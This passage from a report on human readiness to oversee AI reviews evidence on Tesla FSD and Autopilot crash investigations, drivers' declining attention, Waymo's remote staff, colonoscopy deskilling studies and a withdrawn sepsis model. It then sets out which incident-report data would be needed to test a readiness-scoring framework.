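Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does more of the driving than Autopilot but also requires constant supervision. In October 2024, NHTSA began to investigate FSD crashes in glare, dust and other conditions that make it hard for the cameras to see. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA, 2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

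NHTSA then moved to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation. It is examining whether FSD can detect that its view has deteriorated and warn the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

This technical fault makes human readiness harder to achieve. Training could teach drivers to be careful in glare, but a driver cannot see the car's camera images or know that the software has lost track of the vehicle ahead. A framework that scores the driver and the software separately could miss this, because the driver's ability to respond depends on what the software reports.

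The fatal crash also shows how slowly evidence can reach a regulator. It happened in November 2023, but Tesla did not report it to NHTSA until 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the part of FSD that detects poor visibility. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

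In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. Most of the reports concerned intersections, but the investigation also covers railway crossings and driving next to oncoming traffic. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths in crashes where Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn from them about the software or the drivers.

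### How drivers' attention changes

Researchers can learn more about ordinary driving by putting cameras in people's cars. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people as they drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. None had used partial automation before, and each first had 30 minutes of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road.

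Autopilot checked whether drivers were paying attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder. If the driver still did not respond, it added sounds and more urgent messages, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers studied in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to stop a reminder quickly by nudging the wheel. Over the month, they also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the alerts.

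These drivers had become better at satisfying the check and worse at the behaviour it was meant to encourage. Anyone who judged them by their escalated alerts would have concluded that they were becoming safer. A team that answers the same readiness questionnaire every year could also learn which answers score well.

The average also hides large differences between drivers. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and 10 of the 14 drivers had none. All 14 had received the same training, so a training record could not have identified the driver who most needed help.

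The same IIHS release describes a study of 29 people who drove a Volvo with a similar system for four weeks. They were more likely to eat, groom themselves or use electronic devices with the system on than when driving unassisted. Two of the study's three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. Some people relax their attention from the start, so familiarity explains only part of the problem.

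An earlier study found a similar trend with adaptive cruise control, which manages only the car's speed. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that as drivers of a Range Rover Evoque got used to the system, they became much more likely to look at or pick up a phone while it was on, but they did not text more often.

These studies are small, and none of the results above covers years of ownership. Mueller and colleagues analysed drivers' behaviour only during the alerts and in the 10 seconds on either side, so they could not measure attention over whole journeys. The study also did not show that more crashes followed. Frequent short glances away may be less dangerous than a few long ones, although if they become too frequent, drivers pay too little attention to the road between them.

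### Driverless cars and their remote staff

Robotaxis have no driver and rely on remote staff for help. The best crash record comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The uncertainty interval was wide, from 39% to 99% fewer, because such crashes are rare.

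The researchers worked for Waymo, and they had to estimate human drivers' crash rate from police records that miss some crashes. Even so, the difference is large. It reflects the cars and the remote staff together, so it does not show how well the staff do their jobs.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a weakness in how Waymo's cars rely on remote staff. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion.

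The staff may all have been competent, but there were too few of them to handle a sudden peak in requests. If 20 cars send requests to one operator at the same moment and each request takes a minute, the last car waits 19 minutes, even if the operator is idle for the rest of the hour. An assessment of remote staff therefore needs to test peak demand as well as average demand, which a questionnaire about skills or attitudes would not do.

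Crash statistics also leave out cars that stop in the wrong place. In a June letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect reports of sudden stops and interference with emergency services. They cited a news report in which officials said five Waymo cars had blocked first responders during a shooting.

Remote staff who only answer requests for help cannot catch some faults. A petition to NHTSA alleges that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). When the agency opened the case in October 2026, it had four reports and no crashes, and had yet to decide whether to investigate further. If the allegation is right, a car that does not detect that it is speeding would not request help, so someone would have to notice the pattern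 in the fleet's data.

### Detecting growths without AI

Clinicians' readiness can also change as they use AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who had become used to such a tool did worse without it.

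Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the day. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done on non-AI days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%), and afterwards in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one patient in 17. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

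#### Reasons to doubt the result

The study had no comparison group of similar centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

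The results with AI make this explanation more plausible. In the second period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they had it. If AI improves detection, as it generally does in randomised trials, something else probably lowered the rate in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that loss of skill lowered the rate when doctors worked without AI, which made AI look more helpful than it was. Their data fit either explanation or a mixture of the two.

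Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls, and unusually high results tend to drop when measured again, just as unusually low trustSense scores tend to rise. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

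It is unclear how much harm the fall would cause. Centres with higher detection rates tend to prevent more cancers, but the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). In a published reply to letters about the study, the researchers said their work raised hypotheses that need rigorous trials.

#### What later studies found

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms.

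| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before AI, then on non-AI days while they used it on other days | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Before AI, then after its removal | 28.3% and 27.2%, no clear change |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | Before AI, then after its removal | 31.9% and 36.3%, no clear change after adjustment |
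| Okumura and colleagues | In rooms without AI while other rooms had it | Did not decline |

(The Norwegian figures count patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.)

The Norwegian result makes a large, lasting loss of skill unlikely for experienced doctors, although a smaller one is still possible. Pedersen and colleagues note that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without it. A loss of attention might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI.

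The Polish arrangement is closer to a hospital's AI failing for a day, because the doctors would still expect its help the next morning. The Japanese study is also closer to that situation, and it found no decline. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and that improvement could have hidden a decline.

Averages again hide individual changes. Detection fell for three of the six experienced Norwegian doctors and rose for the other three. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, but chance could explain much of that drop because the rates are based on about 200 to 260 patients in each period.

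AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later had better results, although the study covered only six doctors and used existing records. A 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent. That is fairer than the description in *Augmentation or erosion?*, which counts only the Polish study as direct evidence.

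A hospital can act before researchers settle the question. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, recommend separately tracking performance with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. They argue doctors may sensibly shift their effort to other parts of the examination when a tool takes over one task. The hospital needs to know whether they can still do that task if the tool fails.

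### A hospital that switched off its alerts

The staff who work with a system can also catch its failures. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic, a supplier of patient record software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the COVID-19 pandemic changed the hospital's patients. Fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it had, and the model began to produce false alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI stopped using the model in April 2020.

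The case supports assessing teams, because the hospital had people with the expertise to recognise the problem and the authority to turn the model off. A good measure of team maturity should detect both. The case does not show that trustSense would have detected them, but it suggests specific questions to ask, such as who can stop a tool and how quickly.

The committee was responding to false alerts, which clinicians see because they have to deal with them. Nothing appears on the screen when a model misses a patient. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the same model on the hospital's records from December 2018 to October 2019 and found that it had missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Finding those misses required a planned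 study that compared the model's alerts with what had happened to every patient.

### Why a readiness score ages

The evidence on drivers is stronger than the evidence on lost skill in colonoscopy, but both show why assessors should measure readiness more than once. The drivers in the Autopilot study had just completed their training, and their behaviour changed within four weeks, so a readiness score from the day of delivery would have been out of date by then.

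AI_TAF calls for a reassessment when the system changes or new threats appear, but readiness can decline without either. The steering wheel sensor worked the same way all month while drivers learned how to satisfy it. An organisation would therefore also need to reassess on fixed dates, perhaps a few weeks after launch and then every few months.

### What incident data leave out

Incident reports seldom allow a fair comparison between systems. NHTSA does not require manufacturers to report how many cars use a system or how far they drive, so crash counts cannot be converted into rates. The agency describes its reporting scheme as an early warning of defects, a purpose that does not require rates. However, companies and their critics both use the counts to argue about safety.

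The reporting rules also affect how many crashes are counted. NHTSA's scheme covers crashes in which the system was on within the previous 30 seconds, while Tesla's published statistics use 5 seconds, according to the letter from Senator Markey's office. A crash 10 seconds after a driver takes over from FSD counts under NHTSA's rule but not Tesla's. The longer window catches more cases where the system left the driver in a difficult position, but also some where the driver alone caused the crash.

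Manufacturers also differ in how much they know about crashes. NHTSA found that the automatic data Tesla receives comes mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report. Most of the other manufacturers it asked relied mainly on customers to tell them about crashes. A company with better data could therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars are equally safe.

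Even accurate crash rates would not show whether training helps. Suppose trained drivers had 40 crashes in 80 million miles and untrained drivers had 10 in 10 million. The trained drivers crashed half as often per mile, but people who volunteer for training may be more careful anyway, or may drive mostly on quiet motorways. Researchers would have to compare similar drivers on similar roads, or assign the training at random.

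The senators want NHTSA to collect miles driven, road types and operating conditions, which would make such comparisons easier. Their list of proposed data does not include drivers' training or experience with the system. To test a framework that scores human readiness, an incident report would also need to include:

- the readiness score before the incident, its date and whose readiness it described
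- what training the person had, when they had it and how they performed in any test
- how long they had used the system, and whether a recent update had changed it
- what the system showed them and how much time they had to respond
- whether they noticed the error, and what they did about it
- their workload, and whether they had the authority to override or stop the system

Investigators should take the team's readiness score from records made before the accident, because they would probably rate the team lower once they knew the outcome. Organisations would also need to report errors that people caught in time, along with the total number of cases at each readiness level. Otherwise the data would contain only failures, and nobody could tell how often a well-prepared team had prevented one.

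With this information, researchers could test whether AI_TAF is right to give teams rated Medium the same reduction in risk as teams rated Very High, by comparing how often each kind of team lets similar errors cause harm. They would need a lot of data. If Medium teams had 20 harmful incidents and Very High teams had 10 in the same number of cases, equally safe teams would still show a gap at least that large about one time in ten. With 40 incidents against 20, they would do so about one time in 70. Few organisations will have that many serious incidents with one AI system, so organisations would have to pool their records and use the same definitions.
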